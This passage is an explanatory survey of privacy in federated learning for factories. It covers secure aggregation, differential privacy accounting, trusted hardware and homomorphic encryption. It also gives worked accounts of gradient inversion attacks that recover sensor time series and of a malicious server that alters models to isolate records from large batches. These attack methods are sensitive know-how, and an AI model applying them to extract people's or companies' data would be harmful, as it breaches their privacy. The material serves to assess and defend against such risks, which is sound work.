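1. Each pair of plants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask.
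2. One plant in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. Each plant sends the server only the masked result.
4. The server adds up the results, and the masks cancel.

Suppose plants A, B and C hold the updates 4, 7 and 2. The masks are 10 between A and B, -3 between A and C, and 6 between B and C.

| Plant | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
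| A | 4 | +10 and -3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | -10 and +6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | +3 and -6 | -1 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server receives 11, 3 and -1. It does not know the masks, so any of these numbers could have come from any update. Masks this small would still give a rough hint of the updates, so the real protocol draws masks evenly from a fixed range of whole numbers and lets sums wrap around, as hours do on a clock. If the range were 0 to 99, C would send 99 instead of -1, and the total of 113 would wrap around to 13.

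A real update needs one mask for every parameter. To avoid exchanging millions of numbers, each pair of plants agrees on one short secret, which both plants expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. For a weighted average, each plant multiplies its update by its number of records and masks both the product and the count.

If C's connection fails after the plants have agreed on their masks, the server has only the masked updates of A and B, 11 and 3. These sum to 14, but the unmasked updates sum to 11. The extra 3 comes from the masks that A and B share with C. So that the server can remove it, each plant splits the secret behind its masks into pieces beforehand and gives one to each of the other plants. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. A and B send the server their pieces of C's secret, and the server uses them to calculate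 the extra amount and subtract it.

This repair can expose C's update. If C's message was only late, the server has both C's -1 and C's masks, which sum to -3. Subtracting the masks gives C's update, 2. A dishonest server could get the same result by pretending that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each plant add a second mask that it does not share directly with anyone. If C's second mask is 20, C sends 19. For each plant, the others will help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the second mask, but never both. A server that learned C's pairwise masks would be left with 22, and without the 20 it could learn nothing about C's update from that number.

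The protocol needs the cooperation of more than half of the clients if the server is honest-but-curious, and more than two-thirds if it may lie about who dropped out. With three plants, more than two-thirds means all three, so none could drop out. *FederBoost* (2020) simplifies the protocol by assuming that large organisations will stay online until it ends. That seems reasonable for factories, which can also restart a failed round easily. Unlike phones, which cannot verify each other's identity and must let the server relay their keys, plants can exchange keys when they sign the contract. This stops the server from impersonating one of them.

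The protocol multiplied each phone's traffic by 1.73 for 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit values. The traffic formula from the same paper gives a factor of about 1.13 for three plants and a model the size of ENN's, because each masked number takes 18 bits instead of 16. ENN would probably lose more by giving up its compression. Masks cancel only where all plants send the same entries, so each plant could no longer send just the parts that had changed most. On small devices, the fixed amount of data needed to exchange keys matters more. For 100 meters and a model of 1,000 parameters, the formula gives nearly 13 times the plain traffic, though this is only about 25 KB per meter.

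The sum stays visible. In an example from Bonawitz and colleagues, the server can tell that at least one user in a group typed a certain word, but not which user. This is good protection among thousands of phones, but among three plants the server would learn that one of them had recorded a bearing failure, and the vendor's service records might show which. Plant A also knows that it sent 4, so it can work out that B and C together sent 9. And the masks guarantee little if a malicious server alters the model so that one client's data dominate the sum.

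### A limit on what the result can reveal

Secure aggregation does not change the sum, so the trained model is the same as without it. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* calls differential privacy the strongest known form of output privacy. It requires some randomness in the training, so that the same data can lead to many different models, and it limits how much one unit of data can change the odds of each. The formal definition, as *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives it, is that a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

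$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(y) \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$ and every two datasets $x$ and $y$ that differ in one unit. The unit could be a single reading or everything a plant holds, and the guarantee covers nothing larger.

Let $x$ contain the record of the day a bearing overheated, and let $y$ be the same dataset without it. Suppose the finished model has some telltale feature 10% of the time when the record is missing. With epsilon at 1 and delta at 0, the feature can appear at most 27% of the time when the record is present. Delta is a small allowance on top, often one in a million or less. The formula also limits how sure an attacker can become. These are the limits for someone who thought at first that the record was as likely to be there as not:

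| Epsilon | Factor $e^{\epsilon}$ | Most certain the attacker can be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

A real attacker would usually learn less than this limit allows. The limit's advantage over rounding or large batches is that it holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists this as a core property called post-processing, which means that no calculation on the released result can weaken the guarantee.

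But a privacy guarantee with a large epsilon gives little protection. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) presented a test in which volunteers attacked federated models trained on soybean and dog DNA. The clients were small, some with about 50 records. The organisers set epsilon to at least 5 on the easier data and at least 20 on the harder, because the models were otherwise too inaccurate to be worth attacking. Some attacks tried to infer whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). The best of these worked about equally well on models trained with an epsilon of 10, an epsilon of 200 and no noise. It was right 80% of the time against the most exposed client.

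Reconstruction was harder, with attackers recovering under 10% of the identifying genes in one problem and up to 40% in the other. The noise made little difference there either. DNA data is a difficult case, with thousands of columns and few rows, but a plant with 50 labelled faults and 2,400 vibration readings for each has data of a similar shape.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the model with an epsilon of 200 as differentially private. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, explains how to judge such claims. A plant should at least ask for epsilon, delta and the unit of privacy, since the claim cannot be interpreted without all three.

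### Clipping, noise and the number of rounds

Training achieves differential privacy in two steps, clipping updates and adding noise. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. The gradient of the one-neuron pump model was (-0.5952, -0.336, -0.768) for the weights and -0.96 for the bias, so its length is 1.41 (the square root of the sum of the squares). With a limit of 1, the plant divides all four numbers by 1.41 and gets (-0.423, -0.239, -0.546) for the weights and -0.682 for the bias.

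Clipping alone does not hide the readings, because dividing the weights by the bias still returns 0.62, 0.35 and 0.80. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that clipping barely hindered attacks. Clipping limits how much any contribution can matter, so that the designer knows how much noise will cover it. The noise usually comes from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the clipping limit times a number called the noise multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, the random draws might be 0.8, -1.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Once this noise is added, the division returns about -2.1, 7.3 and 1.3, although the readings can only lie between 0 and 1.

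Each round releases another noisy result, and an attacker can combine them. The simplest bound adds up the epsilons, so 100 rounds at 0.48 each would cost 48. Sharper accounting uses a measure called zCDP, written $\rho$, which also adds up over rounds but converts into a smaller epsilon. If a client takes part in $T$ rounds with noise multiplier $\sigma$, then

$$\rho = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \epsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

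With a noise multiplier of 10 and a delta of one in 100,000, the loss grows like this:

| Rounds | $\rho$ | Epsilon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 2 | 11.6 |

Quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles epsilon. This hurts factories, which contribute to every round, more than phones.

### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, it has to see the sum, and perhaps every update, before the noise is added. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* notes that this arrangement gives no protection if someone hacks the server. If each client instead adds enough noise to protect its own message, nobody has to trust the server, but the noise from all the clients adds up in the sum. In a third arrangement, each client adds only a share of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, not the individual messages.

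Suppose three plants need noise with a standard deviation of 6 on their sum. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, which gives these figures:

| Who adds the noise | Each plant adds | Noise on the sum | The plants must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server | 0 | 6 | The server |
| Each plant, in full | 6 | 10.4 | Nobody |
| Each plant, a share, with secure aggregation | 3.5 | 6 | The masks, and each other to add noise |

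If every client adds the full noise, the sum is 100 times noisier than with server noise for 10,000 phones, but only 1.7 times noisier for three plants. With so few plants, though, even noise of 6 may hide the signal. Sharing the noise among clients gives weaker protection in small groups. If two of the three plants collude, they can subtract their own shares, leaving the third with noise of 3.5 instead of 6.

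The privacy gained from added noise can depend heavily on the number of participants. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google looked for new words that users of its phone keyboard, Gboard, were typing. Each phone added its own noise, with an epsilon of 10 per word, which by itself guarantees almost no privacy against the server. Combining the answers of 500,000 phones per step lowered epsilon to 0.315 for anyone who saw only the combined result, a reduction that three plants are too few to achieve.

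### Trusted hardware and homomorphic encryption

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory hidden even from the computer's owner. The processor can issue a signed fingerprint of the program running inside, so a plant can check the program before sending any data. The plant then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's operator. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer what a chip is processing from traces such as timing, and say they expect more to be found. Their system for Android therefore runs secure aggregation inside trusted hardware, so that breaking the chip's protection would not expose individual contributions.

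Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The plants encrypt 4, 7 and 2, the server adds the encrypted values, and the result decrypts to 13. The server must not hold the decryption key. NIST's solution is to give the key to another participant, who decrypts only totals and does not collude with the server, or to split it among the clients. In an industrial federation, a trade association could hold the key while the pump vendor runs the server.

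Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out that the plain method makes the data larger and gives the key holders more work as the model grows. In their protocol, *Willow*, each client encrypts its long update under a short key, and the key holders only help to combine the short keys. For 100,000 values, a client uploads less than 500 KB and the server takes 407 milliseconds per client. If both figures grow in proportion to the model, ENN's 29 million parameters would mean an upload of up to 145 MB and about two minutes of server time per plant and round. A company that retrains overnight could accommodate that.

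Few measurements exist of the overhead of privacy techniques on small industrial devices. Laidi, Merabtine and colleagues, in *Federated Learning in IoT Environments*, reviewed 190 studies and concluded that these techniques tend to reduce accuracy and network efficiency, and that no single solution suits every case. Without measurements on controllers and cheap gateways, there is no sound basis for promising that homomorphic encryption will run on them. This matters much more when every pump or meter is a client than when a plant trains on one ordinary computer beside its historian. Trusted hardware on the server puts less load on small devices, which only have to encrypt their data and upload them once.

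### Google's keyboard models

Gboard is the best-documented large deployment. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty language models trained and launched with clipping and noise, only two of which also used secure aggregation. Daly and her colleagues have since moved the training into trusted hardware. Each phone now checks that a policy naming the only program allowed to process its training data appears in a public log, where outsiders can also read the program. The phone then encrypts the data and attaches the policy. A key service, also running in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to that program, which trains the model and outputs only noisy results.

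Collecting the data before training starts lets the program spread each phone's contributions evenly. The English model drew on 11.8 million uploads. These are the figures for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each:

| | Old system | Trusted hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most rounds that included the same phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two of its contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho$ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

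In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the model then in use. People typed as fast and corrected as much as before, and training took three weeks instead of two months. With a delta of one in ten billion, the conversion formula gives an epsilon of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Other conversions are somewhat tighter. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* equates a $\rho$ of 0.81 with an epsilon of 8.9, where the formula gives 9.4. An epsilon of 4.7 is still a weak worst-case guarantee, even with millions of participants, so a group of only a few plants has reason to doubt any offer of a much smaller epsilon without a loss of accuracy.

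Daly and colleagues also prevented a leak that could occur if the program crashed and repeated a round with fresh noise. Someone could then compare the two noisy results and learn more than either reveals alone. The key service therefore records the restart point saved with the latest released result, and the trusted hardware running the program will not restart from anything earlier. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, though not what they contain.

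For factories, the drawback is that the raw data leave the site, though encrypted. A flaw in the chip could expose two years of readings, whereas a flaw in a conventional federation would expose updates that an attacker would still have to invert. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, about a third as many as ENN's. A plant that joined mainly to keep its readings on site would probably prefer secure aggregation with client noise, even if accuracy is lower.

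### Which adversary each mechanism stops

A thief who copies the server's files is in much the same position as an honest-but-curious operator. Where the table lists noise as stopping an adversary, the strength of that protection depends on epsilon. None of the mechanisms in the table protects the plant's own data historian.

| Mechanism | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Other participants | Holder of the finished model |
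| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data stay on site, plain updates | No | No | No | No |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates, not the sum | Partly | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides single updates, if the key holder does not collude | Only if the key holder checks what it decrypts | No | No |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes, if the chip is sound and clients check the program | No | No |
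| Noise added by the server | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full noise added by each client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared client noise with secure aggregation | Yes | Only while the masks hold | Yes, less so if they collude | Yes |
| Trusted hardware with noise | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes, if the chip is sound and clients check the program | Yes | Yes |

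## Can sensor time series be recovered from updates?

Researchers on both sides of this dispute have experimented mostly on photographs. Factories mostly hold time series, readings taken at regular intervals, and an attack that recovers photographs may work much worse or much better on power readings. Probably the fullest published test is in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Attacking Federated Time Series Forecasting Models* (Meijer, 2024). Meijer found that existing attacks performed poorly on models that forecast electricity use and air quality, and designed a new attack, TS-Inverse, with four colleagues.

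### One gradient, two days of readings

A forecasting model predicts future readings from past ones. With electricity data, one training record covers two days, with the first day as the input and the second as the target. At one reading every 15 minutes, each day has 96 readings.

The future readings are the training target, as the label is in image classification. A label comes from a short list, so a server can often work it out from the signs in the last layer's gradient. The future readings are 96 separate numbers that can take any value, and they are as private as the past readings, so the attacker has to recover both.

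Meijer attacked one series from each of four datasets. Electricity 370 records the power use of 370 customers every 15 minutes. London Smartmeter covers 5,560 households every half hour, a private dataset covers 37 households every 15 minutes, and KDD Cup 2018 contains hourly air quality at 59 places in Beijing and London. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that has access to the model and receives one gradient from one client, computed from a batch of one, two or four records. It also has auxiliary data, which consists of other series similar to the client's.

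The thesis scores reconstructions by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). For each reading, this divides the gap between the true value $S_i$ and the recovered value $\hat S_i$ by the average of the two, and then takes the mean over all *N* readings:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2\,|S_i - \hat S_i|}{|S_i| + |\hat S_i|}$$

The score ranges from 0, a perfect copy, to 2, the worst possible result. At a score of 0.08, the attacker typically reconstructs a true reading of 1 kW as about 0.92 or 1.08 kW. At 0.5, the reconstruction is about 0.6 or 1.67 kW. The score exaggerates small errors in quiet periods. If an idle machine draws 0.01 kW and the attacker's guess is 0.03 kW, the error for that reading is 1.0, although the difference has no practical importance.

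### Why the tricks for photographs fail

Geiping and colleagues improved their reconstructions of photographs partly by penalising guesses in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Suppose a household's successive readings are 0.3, 0.3, 2.3 and 0.3 kW, with the oven on during the third. The differences between neighbouring readings add up to 4 kW. A flat line at 0.8 kW uses the same energy and has no differences, so the penalty favours it over the true readings. Household readings contain many such jumps. When Meijer added the smoothing penalty to the attack, the reconstructions became less accurate and lost fine detail.

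Geiping and colleagues also compared only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, which makes time series harder to recover. The length hardly matters for a photograph, because the attacker can get the label another way, but in forecasting it carries much of the information about how high the future readings were. Some of the days that this attack recovered from Electricity 370 had the right shape but readings that were too low.

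The older method from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which uses squared differences, recovered the future readings better. With its original search procedure, however, it recovered the past readings only from the simplest network.

### What TS-Inverse adds

TS-Inverse also adjusts made-up data until the gradients match, but it changes both the measure of distance and the penalties. The attacker looks for past readings $x'$ and future readings $y'$ that minimise

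$$\sum_i \big|\nabla_i L(x', y') - g_i\big| + \lambda_P P + \lambda_T T + \lambda_Q Q$$

The first term sums the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two gradients. $P$, $T$ and $Q$ penalize breaking the daily cycle, departing from the trend and leaving a range that the attacker has learned to expect, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of one penalty.

Absolute differences matter because squaring makes small mismatches almost negligible. An entry that is off by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the absolute distance but only 0.0001 to the squared one, so a search that minimizes squared distance does little to correct it. On the hardest of the non-recurrent models, with one record in the batch, the error on past readings was 0.377 when the attacker compared directions, 0.236 with squared differences and 0.081 with absolute ones. On the two simpler networks, no measure was consistently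 better.

The cycle penalty compares the guess for each time of day on the first day with the guess for the same time on the second. The trend penalty measures how far the guess is from a straight line. Both use general knowledge of how such series behave, as the smoothing penalty does for photographs.

The learned range needs auxiliary data. As in *Learning To Invert*, the server trains a second model on gradients that it computes from similar series. For each time step, this model predicts the 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% quantiles of the reading. The server gives the model the client's gradient to get a range, then searches for a series whose gradient matches the client's, penalising guesses outside that range.

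For a batch of one record, the attacker can calculate the future readings directly instead of searching for them. All the non-recurrent models in the thesis end in a fully connected layer, so the division that exposed the pump's readings also gives the input to that layer. The attacker can then calculate the model's forecast from this input and its error from the bias gradients. The forecast and its error together give the true future readings.

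### Results by type of model

The thesis compares three non-recurrent designs. The simplest is a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The second is a small convolutional network. The third is a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a design for time series whose filters reach further back with each layer. During training the TCN also switches off a random tenth of its connections, a technique called dropout, and the attacker does not know which ones. These are the errors for Electricity 370 with absolute differences and no penalties:

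| Model | Readings | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Past | below 0.001 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| Fully connected | Future | below 0.001 | 0.436 | 0.557 |
| Convolutional | Past | 0.002 | 0.167 | 0.206 |
| Convolutional | Future | below 0.001 | 0.464 | 0.594 |
| TCN | Past | 0.081 | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| TCN | Future | below 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.131 |

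When the batch holds a single record and the network is simple, the server can recover both the past day and the next day almost exactly. A TCN slightly blurs the recovered past day but does not protect the next day. With a second record in the batch, the server no longer has an exact method, and the error is 0.15 or more in all but one row of the table.

Future readings are harder to recover from the simple networks than from the TCN once the batch has two records. Perhaps this is because the simple networks use sigmoid functions, which squeeze their outputs into a narrow range. Two different days then produce similar inputs to the last layer, so the attacker cannot easily tell which forecast error belongs to which day.

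Errors were mostly larger for the London household. With four records, the error in the recovered past readings was 0.428 for the fully connected network and 0.777 for the TCN, and the error in the future readings was above 1 for the two simple networks. Electricity 370 follows a regular daily pattern, whereas the household's power use is irregular.

The penalties recover much of what the batch hides. This table gives the error on past readings for the TCN and a batch of four, with each penalty used alone at its best strength:

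| Series | No penalty | Daily cycle | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity 370 | 0.515 | 0.163 | 0.281 |
| London household | 0.603 | 0.467 | 0.495 |
| Private household data | 0.956 | 0.372 | 0.475 |

On Electricity 370, the trend penalty was so strong that it flattened the recovered past readings into a straight line. This had a lower error than the noisy guess it replaced but gave the attacker almost no information about the day. The learned range did best on that series, with an error of 0.144 on past readings and 0.024 on future ones. At an error of 0.144, a reading of 1 kW would be recovered as roughly 0.87 or 1.15 kW. Overall, TS-Inverse reduced error by a factor of two to ten compared with earlier attacks.

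A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse. In the thesis, the strength of each penalty was chosen by measuring the error against the true series, which an attacker doesn't have. A poor choice can be worse than no penalty. On the London data, the weakest cycle penalty raised the error from 0.603 to 0.838. An equipment vendor could tune the attack on its own similar recordings, but a thief with only the update would have to guess.

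Part of the improvement may also come from the auxiliary data rather than from the client's gradient. An attacker who has seen many similar customers could guess a plausible day of data for this one without any update, just as the pre-trained generator in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues produced clear pictures that depended little on the clients. To measure how much the update leaks, one has to subtract what the attacker could have guessed without it.

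### Recurrent models

Many forecasters use recurrent networks, which read a series one value at a time and keep a memory of earlier values. Meijer found that a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), was harder to invert than the other designs. A GRU applies the same weights to every reading, so each number in the gradient combines the effects of the whole day's readings, and its gates discard some of the information.

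Existing attacks that compared updates by squared difference still recovered the future readings from these models, but their reconstructions of the past readings lacked detail. Attacks that compared the directions of updates produced values outside the possible range. *Learning To Invert* recovered some of the shape of the Electricity 370 series, but none of the detail of the private household series. Meijer concludes that GRUs preserve privacy better than non-recurrent models.

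A plant should be careful about relying on this protection. Forecasting programs usually cut a long series into many overlapping windows, so Tuesday's readings are the future half of one record and the past half of the next. A server that recovers only the future half of every record would still end up with the whole series. The protection is more convincing for a model that predicts something other than readings, such as a fault type or remaining life.

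### Extreme values and faults

In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Home Applications Using Gradient Inversion Algorithms*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that household metering data was more likely to leak with small batches, few training iterations and extreme values. The batch and iteration results agree with the image studies. The result on extreme values fits Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's finding that most of the records they recovered from a large batch were unusual.

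The pump model shows one reason. Suppose a batch has three records from healthy bearings at 54 °C and one from a worn bearing at 96 °C. The model has seen many healthy bearings, so it underestimates their wear by only 0.02 each, but it underestimates the worn bearing's wear by 0.60. The bias gradients are -0.04 for each healthy record and -1.20 for the worn one. The worn record therefore makes up 1.20/1.32, or 91%, of the mixture that division returns, and the recovered temperature is 92 °C, compared with a plain average of 64.5 °C. Each healthy record contributes only 3% of the mixture and is well hidden.

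Averaging therefore gives the least protection to the records a plant most wants to hide, those of rare faults. Further training may widen this gap, because the model's errors on normal operation shrink quickly while its errors on rare faults stay large. Sceptics of these attacks found that trained models resist them better than new ones, and this may well also be true for ordinary industrial records.

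The penalties, however, make faults harder to recover. A cycle penalty counts against a guess that contains a sudden stoppage, and a range learned from healthy machines may exclude readings from an overheated one. Average error is the wrong measure for fault data, because an attacker who relies on such penalties could score well and still miss the event that matters. For example, if one reading in a day of 96 spikes to 1.0 and the attacker recovers it as 0.3, with every other reading exact, the sMAPE is 0.011. That is an excellent result by the standards of the tables above, even though most of the spike is missing.

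### Several sensors at once

Industrial models often combine vibration, temperature and current from the same machine. *Mutual Gradient Inversion* (2024) tested attacks on models that take in several kinds of signal, and reports that these models leak more than models that take in only one. The attack uses what the signals share, such as their label, to help recover each of them. In a factory, the signals would share the state of the machine. If a bearing is failing, its temperature and vibration should both show it, so an attacker who has recovered the temperature well can reject vibration guesses that suggest a healthy bearing.

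Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also recovered sensor data from a larger batch, reconstructing all 64 records of phone-sensor features. The features were summary values rather than a raw signal, but many industrial fault models also use summary values. Their method requires trying every possible label, which works for a fault classifier with a few classes but would not work for a forecaster. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) also reports substantial risks with wearable sensors, but it tested whether an attacker could tell that a record had been in the training data, which is easier than recovering the record.

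### Batteries, but apparently not bearings

Vibration data is the usual input for diagnosing rotating machines, but nobody seems to have published a gradient inversion attack on it. Little-noticed tests on pressure or other process data may exist. The published test closest to industrial equipment appears to be on batteries.

*Privacy Auditing of Lithium-Ion Battery Ageing Model by Recovering Time-Series Data* (2025) used data from ten commercial lithium-ion cells. Over 23 months, a laboratory repeatedly charged the cells and discharged them in a pattern that imitates city driving. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted the change in capacity from current and voltage. The attacker saw one client's update before the server combined it with any others.

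The researchers tried two attacks. In the first, the attacker starts from a random signal, changes it at random and keeps only the changes that bring its gradient closer to the real one. The reported error settled at 0.0000005, or three times that when the client added noise. This error seems to measure the gap between the gradients, not between the signals. The signals can be far apart even when the gradients match, as with the single made-up pump record that produced exactly the same gradient as two real ones. In the plots, the recovered signal follows the original closely up to about the 60th time step, where the original drops suddenly, and does not quite match it after that.

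In the second attack, the attacker takes recordings from a battery that was not used in training, computes the gradient each would produce and looks for the best match. This got the gradients much closer. The researchers say that it works only if the recordings represent the victim's data well, which is a serious limit for an outsider. A pump maker, however, could run its test-bench recordings of every known fault through the shared model and see which gradient comes closest to a customer's update. This would not reconstruct the customer's signal, but the pump maker might not need the signal. Learning that the update resembles one from a cracked outer ring at half load would already reveal most of what the customer wants to keep secret.

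The battery result is limited evidence about vibration, which differs from household power in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty-Based Client Clustering for Fleet-Wide Fault Diagnosis* (2023), a study of federated bearing diagnosis, uses signals with 12,800 readings a second. At that rate, the signal from a shaft that turns 25 times a second (1,500 rpm) roughly repeats every 512 readings. This cycle is far more regular than a household's daily one, and the machine's maker knows the shaft's speed. A cycle penalty should therefore work well for faults that repeat with every turn, such as imbalance. Guo and colleagues, who diagnosed pumps for ENN, however, describe bearing damage as producing intermittent impacts. These do not usually line up with the turns of the shaft, so the penalty would tend to remove them.

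They also convert vibration into frequencies before training, so an attack on their kind of model would recover the strength of each frequency, not the original waveform. The plant would still be exposed, because engineers identify faults from those strengths.

### What a plant with few records should assume

When a plant trains a small, non-recurrent model on a few dozen records and sends an update after every small batch, the evidence favours the researchers who treat its updates as copies of the data. With one record per update, the server can reliably recover a nearly exact copy. With two to four records, a server that has similar data can recover a rough copy of a regular series and a poor copy of an irregular one. The thesis reports results only for batches of up to four, so the best evidence for larger batches is still the work on images and movement features.

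If a model is very small, no attack can recover all the readings in a batch from one update. A model with 1,000 parameters produces an update of 1,000 numbers, while a batch of 32 two-day electricity records holds 6,144 readings.

Frequent updates weaken this limit, because a plant with few records reuses the same ones. The averaged gradient of two pump records gave the server only four numbers for eight unknowns. If the plant sends another gradient from the same two records after the shared weights have changed, the server has eight numbers, which for this model are enough to calculate both records exactly, apart from their order. Recovery is less straightforward for large networks, but attackers already use the same principle. *Privacy Auditing of Lithium-Ion Battery Ageing Model by Recovering Time-Series Data* cites an attack that combines gradients from several rounds to improve reconstruction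 even with large batches.

The sceptics have the stronger case when a plant trains a recurrent model for many local steps on thousands of varied records. Even then, they are extrapolating from experiments on photographs, because the time series attacks described here used a single gradient rather than an update from long local training.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

Public bearing data would be enough for a good test. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty-Based Client Clustering for Fleet-Wide Fault Diagnosis* uses three such datasets, including the Case Western Reserve University set, a standard reference, and one with recordings from 6 healthy and 26 damaged bearings under four working conditions. Researchers could give each simulated plant about 50 labelled faults, train an ordinary diagnostic model, and try to reconstruct the recordings from the updates in every round.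 They would need to vary the batch size up to at least 32 and compare updates from a single gradient with updates from a full local pass. They should also test one attacker who has recordings of the same bearing type from other machines, as a vendor would, and one who has none.

A bearing specialist or a separate diagnostic program would then try to identify the fault and its severity from each reconstruction. These results should be compared with the guesses of an attacker who has the same auxiliary recordings but no update. If the update does not improve the guesses, the sceptics are right about plants of this kind, at least for the attacks tried. If the update reveals the fault's type and severity when the recordings alone do not, the plant has lost the information it wanted to protect, even if the reconstructed waveform is poor.

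A failed attack does not show whether the update lacked the information or the search was poor. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a quick test of whether the attacker's objective singles out the true data. For a vibration signal, one could go from a wrong recording to the true one by blending them in small steps, and compute the gradient distance at each step. If the distance falls steadily and reaches its minimum only at the true recording, a better search could probably find it. If the distance is nearly flat, or just as low elsewhere, the update does not contain enough information to identify the recording.

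A plant can run this probe on its own data before it joins a federation. It already has the true recordings and needs only the shared model and the training program, which it will receive anyway.

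## Can the coordinating server be trusted?

The server in Meijer's tests only read what the clients sent, and the tests stopped at batches of four records. A server that also alters the model before sending it out can recover records exactly from batches about a thousand times larger. Du and colleagues dismissed such attacks as unrealistic because they expect clients to notice them. Whether they are right depends on who runs the server and whether anyone at the plant examines the models it sends.

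### Who might run the server

An equipment maker, a cloud company or one of the participating plants could run the server, and an intruder could take it over. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming a fully compromised server is too strong in most cases, because companies keep their servers in controlled environments. That is reasonable for outside intruders, but an equipment maker that runs the server already has access to it.

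An operator with a good name risks its reputation by cheating, because the altered model arrives on the plant's own computer, where someone may examine it later. An intruder has less to lose but must keep control of the server throughout the attack. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) add in *Cutting Through Privacy* that anyone who can intercept the traffic between server and client could carry out the same attack, so a plant also needs to verify that each model comes from the server.

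### One record between two lines

A malicious server can alter a model so that it separates the records in a large batch by sorting them. Each ReLU neuron responds to only some records. If the plant's records are pins stuck in a sheet of paper, each neuron is a straight line across the sheet and responds only to the pins on one side of it. In an ordinary model the lines run in all directions. The server makes them parallel by giving every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias.

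If exactly one record falls between the thresholds of two neighbouring neurons, the two neurons respond to the same records except for that one. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's leaves only its contribution, and the server can then recover that record's readings by division, as it would from a batch of one.

Suppose the neurons' thresholds sort pump records by bearing temperature, and a batch holds records at 54, 72 and 96 °C. Two neighbouring neurons have thresholds of 70 and 80 °C.

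| | Records it responds to | Bias gradient | Weight gradient for vibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron with its line at 70 °C | 72 °C and 96 °C | -0.70 | -0.46 |
| Neuron with its line at 80 °C | 96 °C | -0.50 | -0.40 |
| Difference | 72 °C | -0.20 | -0.06 |

Dividing -0.06 by -0.20 gives 0.30, the vibration reading of the 72 °C record. The other sensors' readings can be recovered the same way. A thousand more records above 80 °C would not change the result, because they would add the same amount to both neurons and cancel. This works only if each record has the same effect through every neuron, so the server also has to alter the later layers.

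The server does not know in advance where the records lie. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on knowing roughly how the client's data were distributed, but the attack by Diana and colleagues requires only the range of possible values. In the first round, the server spaces the lines evenly over that range. If two neighbouring neurons return the same result, the gap between them contains no records, and the server ignores it in later rounds. It adds more lines to the other gaps and repeats the process until the records are separated. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the batch size.

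### Batches of up to 4,096 records

The method that Diana and colleagues used for comparison draws lines in random directions, some of which may separate a single record from all the others. It can only isolate records at the outer edge of the cluster. Diana and colleagues proved that, for randomly scattered records, the share at the edge shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, and is smaller when each record has fewer readings. A plant with a dozen sensors would therefore have been fairly safe from that method. Parallel lines don't have this limit, because a line only has to pass between two neighbouring records.

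Their tests used a network with 1,000 neurons in a fully connected first layer. The tabular data came from 30 people who each wore a phone at the waist, with 561 summary values from the motion sensors per record. These are the shares of a batch of 4,096 records that each attack recovered exactly:

| Rounds | Parallel lines | Random lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 31.9% | 0.33% |
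| 10 | 70.9% | 0.62% |
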